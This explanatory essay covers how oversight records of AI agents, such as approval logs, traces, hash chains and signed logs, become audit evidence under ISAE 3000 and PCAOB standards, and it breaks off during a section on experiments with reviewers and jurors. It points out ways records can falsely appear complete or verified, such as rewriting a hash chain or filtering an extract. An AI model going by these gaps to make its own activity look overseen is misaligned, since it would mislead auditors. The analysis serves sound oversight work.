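# Designing Evidence of AI Oversight That External Auditors Can Interpret

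## Oversight records and what auditors do with them

Organisations that run AI systems usually keep records of how people and software supervise those systems. For example, a company might pay invoices using an AI agent, which is a program built around an AI model that takes actions such as moving money or sending email. The company may keep a list of who approved each payment, a transcript of what the agent did beforehand, and a list of payments that a spending limit blocked. Each is an oversight record, meaning any record kept to show that an organisation supervised or restrained an AI system as it claims. Auditors, bank supervisors, regulators and specialist evaluators read these records from outside the organisation and have to decide how much of its claim to believe.

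Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a small example, made up for teaching. A firm has an agent that summarises the documents in a case folder and emails them out, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. One entry in the agent's log contains the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | tx-23 |
| Acting for | user:alvarez |
| Tool | send email |
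| Recipient | press@example.net |
| Attachment fingerprint | 41ab…07 |
| Confirmation in the agent's interface | user:alvarez, 6 March 2026, 15:40:05 |

An outsider can safely conclude from this entry only that the agent's own software recorded a confirmation of the email in the agent's own chat window, under Alvarez's account. The entry does not show whether Alvarez opened the attachment, noticed that the address belonged to the press, or had the authority to release the document. It also does not show whether other emails went out without an entry.

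Zhao compares tx-23 with a second entry, tx-19, which looks much the same but has a permission number issued by a separate authorisation server in place of the confirmation. An auditor can look up that number on that server, but tx-23 contains nothing to look up.

### Traces, policy logs and signed logs

A trace is the step-by-step record of one run of an agent, including the messages it received, its reasoning text, each tool call and the results. The harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, normally writes the trace. Engineers use traces for debugging, so traces tend to be long and to follow the order in which the program ran. A trace can help an auditor find out how an agent came to send an email, but it is a poor source for finding out whether the firm allowed it.

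A policy log records rules being applied: approvals, refusals, limit breaches, and overrides by someone senior. The component that enforces the rule usually writes the entries, which are short. Whether they form an independent record, meaning an account of events from a system outside the audited party's control, depends on which component that is. A payment system or mail gateway that the agent cannot touch produces an independent record, provided that the audited party does not run that system. The agent's own interface, which wrote the confirmation in tx-23, does not. Policy logs also omit most of the context. An entry that reads "approved" gives the outcome of a step but not what was on the approver's screen.

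A signed log carries a digital signature or a hash chain that lets a checker detect later changes. A signed log can be a trace or a policy log, because the term refers only to this protection. The operator of the logging service normally signs the log, and is often the organisation under audit.

### How signatures and hash chains work

Both protections use a hash function, which turns a text or file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a quite different one. The attachment fingerprint in tx-23 is a hash, shortened for display.

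In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also takes in the hash of the entry before it. A toy version is simple enough to do by hand: multiply the previous hash by three, add the amount of the payment, and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, a log of three approved payments comes out like this:

| Entry | Approved payment | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after someone changes entry 2 to $460 |
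|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | $450 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | $75 | 05 | 35 |

For entry 2 the sum is 3 × 20 + 450 = 510, which leaves 10. Someone who later changes $450 to $460 leaves a stored 10 where the calculation now gives 20. Overwriting the 10 only moves the problem down a line, because entry 3 took in the old value and no longer works out at 05. (The toy has a hole in it. Changing $450 to $950 keeps the last two digits the same, and the chain still checks. Real hash functions produce far longer outputs, and their designers aim to make such a match infeasible to find.)

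An editor who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards and produce a consistent chain. An auditor can detect the rewrite by comparing the chain with a checkpoint, which is a copy of the last hash (05) that somebody else saved before the rewrite. Zhao points out that without an independent checkpoint, a chain that verifies may have been rewritten.

A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key that the signer publishes. Signing software computes the signature from the log's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the log. The test fails if even one character of the log has changed. A successful test shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. If the audited firm holds the private key, it can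 edit the log and sign it again.

Signatures and hash chains help show a log's integrity, meaning that its entries have not changed since someone wrote them. A log also needs completeness, meaning that it records every relevant event, and Zhao proves under stated assumptions that signing a firm's own log cannot ensure this.

### From a record to a conclusion

Accountants have a settled procedure for checking other people's statements. They start with the claim, such as "a person approved every payment in March", before anyone opens a log. For claims outside ordinary financial statements, the general international standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

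The auditor also needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging the claim. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the auditor has to consider them before accepting the job. In the standard's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months, and the two can reach different results about the same customers. For the payments, somebody has to decide whether one click covering forty invoices counts as approval, and whether approval can be entered the day after the money left. An auditor who decides this only after reading the log can choose criteria that let almost any log pass.

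Then the auditor gathers evidence, which must be both sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Appropriate evidence is relevant to the claim and reliable. A riskier claim needs more evidence. Better evidence reduces the amount needed, but more evidence, in the IAASB's words, "may not compensate for its poor quality". Even ten thousand entries like tx-23 may not be enough, because they all come from the agent's own interface.

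On reliability IAASB guidance offers some rules of thumb, with a warning that all of them have exceptions:

- Evidence from outside the audited organisation is better than evidence from inside.
- Inside evidence improves when the controls around it work. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch an error, such as a required approval.
- What the auditor saw directly is better than what someone reported.
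- A document from the time is better than a later recollection.

Auditors get more assurance when different sources agree than from any one source alone, and they must do more work when sources disagree. A written assurance from management is necessary but never enough by itself. Assurance is generally harder to obtain about a whole period than about a single moment, which makes a claim about every decision in March, for example, difficult to support.

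The IAASB is now revising the separate standards that govern audits of financial statements. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) keep to general principles instead of naming technologies. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's work plan (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the drafts in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Under the proposals, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied procedures to it, so a signed log that no auditor has tested is not yet audit evidence.

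The drafts also list five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. Auditors would choose the ones that matter for the purpose at hand, although they would always have to consider accuracy and completeness for information that the audited company produced itself. A signature bears mainly on authenticity. (In the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, has more detailed evidence rules of its own.)

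The procedure ends with a conclusion at one of ISAE 3000's two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that "the entity has complied, in all material respects" with a law. This opinion is not certain, because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

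For the payments, a reasonable-assurance engagement might involve picking transfers from the bank's statements, looking for the approval of each one, and testing whether the payment system blocks an unapproved transfer. A limited-assurance engagement might involve only interviewing the finance manager and comparing monthly totals. Because readers easily miss how much these differ, the IAASB requires a limited-assurance report to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. The IAASB does not set a percentage for either level.

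An auditor who cannot get enough good evidence for a claim qualifies the conclusion ("except for" the affected part), declines to give one, or withdraws, depending on how much is missing. An adverse conclusion requires evidence that the claim is materially and pervasively wrong, which a lack of evidence does not show.

### Who reads the records

The accountants' procedure assumes a particular sort of reader, and oversight records reach several others.

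| Reader | Main skill | Time | Basis of access | What the reader puts a name to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Testing claims and controls; usually not AI | A set engagement, often repeated yearly | Contract, backed by law for statutory audits | A signed opinion on a claim |
| Bank examiner | Banking risk and management | Periodic visits; continuous at the largest banks | Legal power to inspect the bank's records | Findings and ratings, usually confidential |
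| Market regulator | Law and investigation, with technical staff in support | Months or years per case | Legal power to demand documents, with orders or fines behind it | A decision that has to survive an appeal |
| Specialist AI evaluator | Testing and reading AI systems | Weeks to months | Mostly whatever the developer agrees to | A published or private report on a system or company |

Auditors and regulators need different things from a record because they have to sign different things. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may hire an expert to interpret a technical log but remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The working papers must also let an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job follow what the auditor did and why, so a trace that only one engineer understands is of little use for them. A regulator similarly needs records that a judge can follow.

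Specialist evaluators can read far more of the technical material, but their access is weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, which typically takes a few weeks, evaluators test a system from outside with limited internal information and take the company's statements largely at face value. In one sample conclusion, the evaluators report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This has the negative form of limited assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that such work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

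The second level takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and closer access to the systems. Evaluators could then report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, but they would still be assuming that nobody was actively deceiving them. The third level requires years of continuous access, and the fourth is meant to work even if the company is trying to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible yet. Their very rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for the lowest level to several million dollars a year for the top two.

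### Legibility

Legibility here means how well a given reader can draw a correct and justified conclusion from a record in the time available. It depends on the reader and the question as well as the record. A cryptographer can easily use a hash chain to check whether anyone altered entry 2, but may not be able to tell from it whether the approver had authority over payments of that size. An accountant with the company's list of approval limits could settle that second question in a minute.

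The word "justified" excludes conclusions that are correct only by luck. If people really did approve 98% of payments, a reader who always answers "approved" will be right 98% of the time without learning anything from the log. Sometimes the correct conclusion is that the record cannot settle the question. In such a case, a record that leads readers to a confident answer is less legible than one that leaves them unsure.

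Extra detail in a log can make an auditor less likely to find what matters, because auditors have limited time. A standard result in decision theory is that free information never lowers the expected quality of an ideal reasoner's decisions, but that reasoner can ignore anything useless. Suppose one line in a log settles the question, and an auditor has time to study fifty lines chosen at random. The auditor is certain to find that line in a fifty-line log, but has only a one in a hundred chance of finding it in a log of 5,000 lines. Competent auditors don't choose lines at random, and search tools improve the odds enormously, but a search only finds what the auditor knew to look for.

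More detail can also mislead a reader. A valid signature is evidence that nobody changed the log, but a reader who doesn't clearly distinguish this from evidence of approval may become more confident that a person approved the payment. Or the log may flag four hundred exceptions, items that a test marks as departing from the rule, of which only three are real breaches. A record can therefore gain information while its reader becomes less likely to reach the right conclusion. How often that happens, and to which readers, is an empirical question.

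Shortening the record can also mislead auditors. Suppose a monthly summary, readable in five seconds, reports that people approved 100% of payments, but the software counts a request as approved whenever nobody responds within an hour. Every reader will wrongly conclude that a person approved each payment, and the summary will have left out the entries they would need to find the error.

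## Company audits: how a system log becomes evidence under Sarbanes-Oxley

Auditors of companies listed in the United States have had to judge system logs for about two decades. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, made a company's controls over its financial reporting subject to their own outside audit. Although the Act predates AI agents, the approvals around an agent that pays invoices matter to the accounts just as they would for a clerk, because the agent moves the company's money.

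Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, with every annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge the report is not misleading. They must also take responsibility for the controls behind it. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether those controls are effective and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

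To form that opinion, the auditor follows the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for audits of internal control. The PCAOB, which the Act created, also inspects audit firms, though not the companies they audit. It inspects firms annually if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least once every three years otherwise, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The auditor therefore has to find the log convincing, and an inspector who may never see the system that produced the log then has to find the auditor's working papers convincing.

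### From the accounts to the log

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice and prepares a payment. A separate payment system, which is ordinary rule-following software, releases the money only after someone on a list of approvers clicks a button. In 2026 this system logged 40,000 payments, each on its own line with the payee, amount, time and approver.

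Under AS 2201, the auditor starts from the financial statements rather than the log, picks out the accounts that could contain a material error (one large enough to matter to investors), and asks "what could go wrong?" in each. Here the agent might pay a forged invoice, and the accounts would then include an expense for goods nobody delivered. Approval by a person is a control against that, and the auditor uses the log only as evidence that the control worked. If another control adequately addresses the same risk, the PCAOB does not require the auditor to test the approvals, and perhaps nobody outside the company will read the log.

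Next, the auditor usually follows one payment from the invoice to the ledger, using the same screens as the staff and asking them questions. This procedure, called a walkthrough, mostly tests the control's design, meaning whether the control would work if everyone operated it as prescribed. If the software records an approval when nobody responds, the log will show 40,000 approvals, but an auditor who watches a payment go through without a click will find the flaw.

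The auditor then tests whether the control operated as designed. The PCAOB ranks the tests by how much evidence they ordinarily give. Asking the staff gives the least and is never enough alone. Observing them gives more, inspecting documents gives more still, and reperforming the control gives the most. Reading an approval log is inspection. To reperform the control, the auditor would take the invoice, purchase order and delivery note behind a payment and decide whether the approver should have approved it. The auditor must also establish that the approver had the necessary authority and competence. The log gives only the approver's name, so the auditor also needs the company's list of approval limits as it stood on the day of the approval.

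### General IT controls

The auditor also has to test the procedures that govern the payment system as a whole. Accountants call these general IT controls, and AS 2201 mentions three areas: access to programs, changes to programs, and computer operations. The payment system's controls in these areas might be as follows.

| Area | What the auditor might test | What could happen if the control fails |
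|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the people who can edit the approver list need that power for their jobs | A clerk adds herself to the list, approves a payment to a friend and removes herself |
| Changes | Whether someone tested and signed off each change to the software | A programmer switches off the approval rule for one supplier |
| Operations | How staff dealt with overnight jobs that failed | The log loses a night's payments and nobody notices |

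The clerk's entry in the log would be accurate, because she was on the approver list when she clicked, and a hash chain over the log would verify. Only the history of the approver list would reveal what she had done, and the company may keep that history in another system or not keep it at all.

General controls also affect how much the auditor can rely on the system's other output. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, shares the IAASB's rule of thumb that a company's internal evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work, and specifically names general IT controls among them. A weak access control therefore casts doubt on every report from the payment system, including reports unrelated to approvals.

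### The extract

Auditors seldom work in the live system. Someone in the company's IT department runs a query and sends them a spreadsheet, which is a new record that can be wrong even if the system's records are right. If the query selects only payments with the status "approved", every line in the spreadsheet will show an approval, because payments without one were left out. Testing 59 lines, or even all of them, would not reveal the missing payments.

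Under AS 1105, the auditor has to test either the accuracy and completeness of such a report or the controls over them. For the payments, the auditor could read the query itself and compare the number of lines and the total amount with the bank's statements. To check that the listed payments are real, the auditor can pick lines from the spreadsheet and trace them to the bank's statements. To check whether any are missing, the auditor has to pick payments from the statements and look for them in the spreadsheet.

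The auditor must also judge whether the report is precise and detailed enough. AS 1105 treats this as part of relevance, which also depends on whether the test addresses the claim directly and when the auditor performs it. A report that correctly counts 3,412 approval clicks in March is too coarse to show whether each payment that month was approved. A report with a line for each payment would be detailed enough. The approval software's source code would add much more detail, but it would show what the approval rule was, not which payments went through it.

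Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work when something suggests that a document is not genuine or that someone has changed it. An auditor could therefore accept a signed log without checking its signature if nothing looked wrong and other tests supported the entries.

### Fifty-nine payments

After verifying the extract, the auditor selects items to test. AS 1105 allows three methods: testing every item, picking specific items such as all payments above $1 million, or drawing a sample to reach a conclusion about the whole set. An auditor who picks specific items cannot project the results to the rest.

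Suppose the auditor draws 59 payments at random and finds a proper approval behind each. If 5% of all payments lacked one, any single draw would have a 95% chance of looking fine, and the chance of 59 clean draws in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or just under 5%.

With a deviation rate above 5%, a clean sample would be rarer still. Auditors therefore conclude with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The confidence level describes how often the method would mislead, not the probability that this company's rate is below 5%. Fifty-nine is the smallest sample that suffices, since at a 5% deviation rate the chance of 58 clean draws is about 5.1%. AS 2201 does not set a sample size, and auditors choose larger or smaller samples according to the risk.

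Even with a clean sample, well over a thousand of the 40,000 payments could be unapproved, since 5% of 40,000 is 2,000. The conclusion also assumes that the 59 payments were drawn at random from a complete list and that the auditor could tell a proper approval from an improper one. If one of the 59 lacks approval, the auditor can only say that the rate of unapproved payments is below about 7.8%. To bring that limit back to 5%, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than one deviation in total.

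### From an exception to a material weakness

Under AS 2201, a single missing approval does not by itself make a control ineffective, because no system of control gives absolute assurance. The auditor has to find out what happened and what it implies for the other payments. A payment that went through during a two-minute outage has different implications from one that went through because the finance director can bypass the approval button.

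If the control is faulty, the auditor grades the fault. The grade decides who hears about it.

| Grade | Meaning in AS 2201, simplified | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control does not let staff prevent or catch errors in time | Management, in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those overseeing the accounts | Also the board's audit committee, in writing |
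| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will get through | Also the public, through an adverse opinion on the controls |

The PCAOB states explicitly that the severity of a deficiency depends on what could go wrong, even if no error has occurred. Suppose the software would let one employee both enter and approve a payment of any size, though no employee did so in 2026. The log would contain 40,000 proper approvals by a second person, and the company could still have a material weakness. A compensating control might keep the deficiency from being that severe. For example, someone outside the payments team could compare the bank statement with supplier records each month, provided that the comparison is precise enough to catch a material error. The auditor also has to consider whether several small deficiencies affecting the same account together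 amount to a material weakness.

One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion. A favourable opinion covers the company's controls as a whole at the end of the financial year, so a company whose approvals failed in March can repair the control in June, let it run long enough for the auditor to test it, and receive a favourable opinion for December. The auditor need not search for faults below the level of a material weakness, and must not issue a report stating that there were none. An outsider therefore can't learn from a section 404 opinion, even a sound one, whether a person approved every payment in March.

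### Testing all 40,000

Software now lets auditors check every payment against a rule. Suppose the rule requires a matching purchase order and an approval within the approver's limit, and the software flags 800 of the 40,000 payments. Ten are real breaches, and the other 790 have innocent explanations, such as an approver who changed her surname. At fifteen minutes each, following up on all 800 would take 200 hours, or 20 hours for each breach found.

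Those hours give the auditor evidence of ten breaches in 40,000, a rate of 0.025%. A random sample of 59 would miss all ten about 98.5% of the time.

| | Random sample of 59 | Rule run over all 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a person looks into | 59 | 800 |
| Time at 15 minutes each | About 15 hours | 200 hours |
| Chance of finding at least one of the ten breaches | About 1.5% | Close to 100%, if the follow-up is careful |
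| What the auditor can report | A rate below 5%, if all 59 are clean | Ten named payments, with amounts and approvers |

The list of ten is often more useful than the rate. If all ten went to one supplier, or one manager approved them all late on Fridays, the auditor has a possible fraud to investigate. If a sample had included only one of the ten, that one would have looked like an isolated error.

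The 200 hours are a real obstacle, so an auditor may want to sample the 800 flags. A random sample of 59 would miss all ten breaches about 46% of the time. Grouping the flags by cause can work better. If 600 of them come from one system migration that garbled approvers' names, the auditor can confirm the cause, set those payments aside and look into the remaining 200. If all ten breaches are among those 200, there are only 19 false leads for each breach. But a real breach may also have a garbled name, in which case the auditor could set it aside with the rest of its group.

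The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) address auditors' use of software to analyse whole populations of transactions. PCAOB staff had found that auditors were doing this and sometimes getting back dozens or even hundreds of items. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that follow the calendar year they first affect the audit of 2026. They do not require auditors to use such software, and the PCAOB lists AI among the technologies they do not specifically address.

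Under the amendments, an auditor who flags items while testing the amounts in an account must determine whether those items, individually or together, point to errors or to faults in the company's controls. The PCAOB did not prescribe how to do this. According to its release, the auditor may group items in some cases, such as when differences between invoices and payments all come from exchange rates, but grouping may be wrong when the items are unrelated. An auditor who tests only specific items must also consider whether the remaining items could contain a material error. If the auditor uses one analysis of the payments both to test the approval control and to test the expenses themselves, it must achieve both purposes.

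Several commenters asked whether a run that flags nothing is enough evidence by itself. The PCAOB declined to say so in general. In its example, software matches the quantities on every invoice to the quantities shipped, and the auditor may still need to examine purchase orders and cash receipts from outside the company. This caution seems right. A full run removes the error that comes from sampling, but it compares one company record with another. If a person clicked "approve" forty times without looking, or the extract omitted the unapproved payments, all 40,000 lines will pass. (How the people who review audits judge such analytics is a separate question, on which researchers have run experiments.)

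### The dispute over outside records

The most contested part of the amendments is a new paragraph, .10A of AS 1105, which covers information that a company receives from outside and then gives to its auditor in electronic form. One example is bank records, which are the obvious independent check on the payment log. At many companies, these records arrive through an automatic feed and the company's own software converts and stores them, so the company has a chance to change them before the auditor receives them.

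Under paragraph .10A(a), the auditor must understand where the information came from and what the company did with it. Under paragraph .10A(b), the auditor must either test whether the company modified the information and what effect any changes had, or test the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

The audit firms objected to part (b). The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents auditors of US public companies, argued against the draft because it seemed to require auditors who relied on controls to test IT controls however low the risk. The PCAOB reworded the paragraph, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator that oversees the PCAOB, approved it in August 2024. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw backed the amendments in the SEC's *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*, arguing that an auditor needs sufficient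 evidence whether or not software helped gather it. Commissioner Hester Peirce worried that the new requirements "could be very expensive". In its approval order, the SEC read the amendments as compatible with a risk-based approach but encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance.

No written guidance had appeared by July 2025. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) then asked the PCAOB to delay paragraph .10A by a year because some firms doubted they could comply in time.

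The PCAOB kept the effective date but relaxed the requirement. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (September 2025), it announced that inspectors would not fault an auditor for skipping the separate test in part (b) if the auditor had concluded there was "no more than a remote possibility" of a change that made the information unreliable. The auditor bases that conclusion on the risk of error in the account, the importance of the information, and the results of other work.

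Staff guidance followed in October, the PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025). It works through three cases:

- A company stores suppliers' invoices as PDF files. There are many suppliers, each invoice is a small part of the total, and the company does not process the files. The auditor can skip the separate test.
- A company receives cash records from its bank through an automatic feed and converts them for its own accounting system. Here the auditor has to test, either by comparing a selection with bank statements already found reliable or by testing the controls over the feed.
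- A company types tax rates into its system and exports them for the auditor, who compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites. That comparison already does the job, so no further test is necessary.

The compromise is sensible for small invoices, where testing each PDF would cost far more than a forger could gain by altering it. But it relies on the auditor's judgement, because the auditor may conclude that a change is unlikely without looking for one. Records of an AI system's actions seem closer to the bank feed, because a company that rents its agent from a vendor might receive the vendor's log, convert it and load it into a database before anyone outside the company asks for it.

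Signatures would be more useful on files from a bank or vendor than on a company's own log, because the bank or vendor would hold the private key. If the company altered a signed file, the file would fail the auditor's signature check. The auditor would still have to ask whether the company handed over all the files.

The dispute may not be over. Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, reports that the PCAOB revised its plans for standards and research around the start of October 2026, after inviting public comments on them for the first time. Paragraph .10A was still in force that autumn.

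### Why auditors test automated controls lightly

An auditor needs many examples of a person's payment approvals because that person can be tired, careless or on holiday. A payment system that blocks unapproved transfers does the same thing each time. Under AS 2201, an automated control like this generally carries less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided that the relevant general IT controls work, so the auditor needs less evidence.

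An automated control can require very few tests. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes testing an automated three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before a company pays. The tester runs one case that should pass and one that should fail, and also tries to exceed the limit on permitted differences. If the software rejects a difference of $101 when the limit is $100, the tester doesn't need to try $102.

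AS 2201 also allows benchmarking, in which the auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline, then relies on that result in later years without repeating the test. This is allowed only if the general controls over changes, access and operations are effective and the auditor continues to test them. The auditor must also verify that the control has not changed since the baseline, for example from a report of the dates on which programmers last compiled the software. This check must cover the tables and settings the control uses, since a correct interest calculation gives wrong answers from a wrong rate table. The auditor has to set a new baseline from time to time.

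Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the human approver with an AI model that decides whether each invoice is genuine and releases the payment. The control is fully automated, but both steps of the argument for treating automated controls lightly are harder to apply to an AI model.

The first step in treating a log as evidence is to infer from a few tests how the control behaves in general. This works for a fixed limit because the auditor can read the rule and see that every amount above $100 is handled the same way. Nobody can read a large model that way. Its output may also vary for the same invoice, because many systems choose among likely answers partly at random. Switching off the randomness helps with a repeated invoice but not with the next one, which will be worded differently. If a model wrongly releases 2% of the invoices it should refuse, it will pass a single test 98% of the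 time and 59 tests in a row about 30% of the time. Ruling out a 2% error rate at 95% confidence takes 149 tests without an error, using invoices drawn at random from the kind of bad invoices the company really receives, which may be hard to collect.

The second step is that an unchanged control keeps working. That can hold for a model if the company freezes the model version, instructions, reference documents and settings. The auditor could then carry forward last year's measured error rate, though not a verdict from two test cases, and only while the invoices stay similar. If forgers learned what the model accepts, the error rate would be higher than last year's. The PCAOB gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which a control written for files with only positive amounts stops working when a file contains negative ones.

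Frequent updates remove the basis for benchmarking. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially suitable for purchased software that the customer cannot modify. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot modify it either, but the vendor can replace it, sometimes without changing its name. If the vendor does so monthly, the company's auditor needs twelve baselines a year, which at 149 tests each is 1,788 tests. A report by the vendor's auditor on the vendor's change controls could help, but the company's auditor would have to check which period and which controls it covered. The report would show at most that the vendor managed its updates properly, not that the new model performs as well as the old one at checking invoices.

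Auditors can still test a model by sampling, as they have always tested the work of people, who also vary. A model can also be run on thousands of test cases overnight, far more than a human approver would accept. Bank supervisors have their own guidance on validating models. But the company does not get the reduced testing that fixed rules allow. The original arrangement is easier to audit: the agent prepares payments, and separate, simple software blocks their release without an approval. The auditor can benchmark that block and spend the time saved on testing whether the approvers exercise any judgement.

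### What inspectors find

Auditors often do too little to test the accuracy and completeness of data and reports from company systems, or the controls over them. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports this failure in about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles. A comment form is an inspector's first written notice to an audit firm of a possible deficiency.

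The PCAOB's press release gave the same 17% as a share of the audits inspected. The staff document is the better guide, because counting comment forms is different from counting audits. Inspectors can write several forms about one audit and none about another. Comment forms do not always become final findings, and inspectors do not choose audits purely at random, so the 17% is not an estimate for all audits. It does show that the problem was common and did not shrink between the two cycles.

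The PCAOB staff's examples would apply to an approval log with little change. Some auditors drew their test items from a list without checking that the list was complete. Others tested a control but not the report that the person operating it relied on. For example, an auditor might confirm that a manager reviews the list of blocked payments each week without checking that the list includes every blocked payment. Inspectors repeatedly found auditors using system reports to predict revenue without assessing whether the reports were reliable. In another case, a company had outsourced its revenue processing. The provider's auditor had specified controls that the company needed to operate, and the company's auditor tested none of them.

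Overall results have improved since then. PCAOB staff reviewed parts of 780 audits in 2025, and Jha reports that 23% had a deficiency serious enough for Part I.A of an inspection report, down from 38% in 2024. Part I.A covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, put Deloitte and Ernst & Young at 5% each. For US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients, the rate was still 32%.

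It is not clear how much of this improvement comes from better auditing. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the chance that random variation explains the largest firms' improvement at 1 in 14,000. The remaining explanations are changes in how firms audit, how inspectors inspect, or how strict the regulator wants to be. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that the board is still working to identify the causes. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that he also intends to revamp the inspection programme, which may make later figures hard to compare with these. The overall rates do not show whether auditors have become better at testing system reports.

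## Experiments on how audit reviewers and jurors judge technical evidence

An inspector's verdict on an audit depends on both what the auditor did and how the inspector interprets the auditor's file. Audit firms have invested heavily in software that analyses whole populations of transactions, but they hesitate to use it fully because they do not know how outside reviewers will judge the results. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments to test whether reviewers mark such work down.

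### Reviewers and the effort heuristic

The Journal of Accountancy's *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020) describes experiments with audit partners and managers who had reviewed other people's audits, either for their own firm's quality control or in the peer reviews run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Participants averaged 17 years of audit experience in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Each acted as an outside reviewer of an invented audit. Half read about a traditional procedure and half about one that used data analytics.

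Auditors who use analytics often still rely on sampling, because they may follow up only some of the items the software flags. Emett and colleagues could therefore write two versions of the audit whose results supported the same statistical conclusion. A reviewer who cared only about assurance should have rated the two versions equally.

The reviewers judged the quality of the procedure, its ability to detect errors in the accounts, and its effect on the auditor's legal risk. Overall, they rated the analytics version lower. They also thought it had taken the audit team less effort, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains the lower rating. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, in which people judge the quality of work by how much effort seems to have gone into it, mostly without noticing. The reviewers were probably right that software had saved the team some work,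 but they were wrong to infer from this that the evidence was weaker.

In the second experiment, each reviewer first read one of two randomly assigned speeches. One stressed the importance of effort, and the other argued that good execution matters more than hard work, since some laborious procedures add little to an audit. Neither speech mentioned analytics. Reviewers who had read the effort speech again rated analytics lower, while those who had read the execution speech rated the two approaches about the same. The execution speech made reviewers less likely to treat effort as a sign of quality, but it did not persuade them that the analytics team had worked harder.

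Because the speeches were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the reviewers' beliefs about effort caused the lower ratings, but weaker evidence that the speech made anyone a better reviewer. Both procedures gave the same assurance, so a reviewer who had become more discerning would have given the same answers as one who had only become more lenient. To tell them apart, researchers would need to include a flawed analytics procedure, such as a test of payment approvals run on a spreadsheet that omits the unapproved payments, and see whether reviewers still caught the flaw after reading the speech.

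Reviewers have reason to consider effort. Kaplan acknowledges in the interview that effort generally leads to better audits, and a reviewer can see hours in a file more easily than assurance. But a company that wants its oversight to look thorough can produce signs of effort with little work. If readers of AI oversight records also judge by effort, they may prefer 5,000 lines of reviewers' comments to a simple payment block that an auditor can test in an hour, even if the block is the better control.

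The experiments do not show how often this happens in real inspections. The participants had experience in peer review and internal quality control, which differ from PCAOB inspection. Real inspectors can also question the audit team and discuss a doubtful case with colleagues. At least one other experiment had a different result. According to a literature review in *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data* (2020), an early version of *Stakeholder perceptions of data and analytics based auditing techniques* (Ballou, Grenier and Reffett, 2021) found that the testing method did not affect peer reviewers' perceptions of quality.

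### Jurors who preferred analytics

That 2020 paper is a draft report of an experiment on jurors that Barr-Pulliam, Brown and Sanderson later published in *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data* (2022). The draft gives fuller figures. The researchers recruited 800 jury-eligible people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read the transcript of an invented trial in which a pension fund sued an auditor for missing a material error in a shipping company's revenue.

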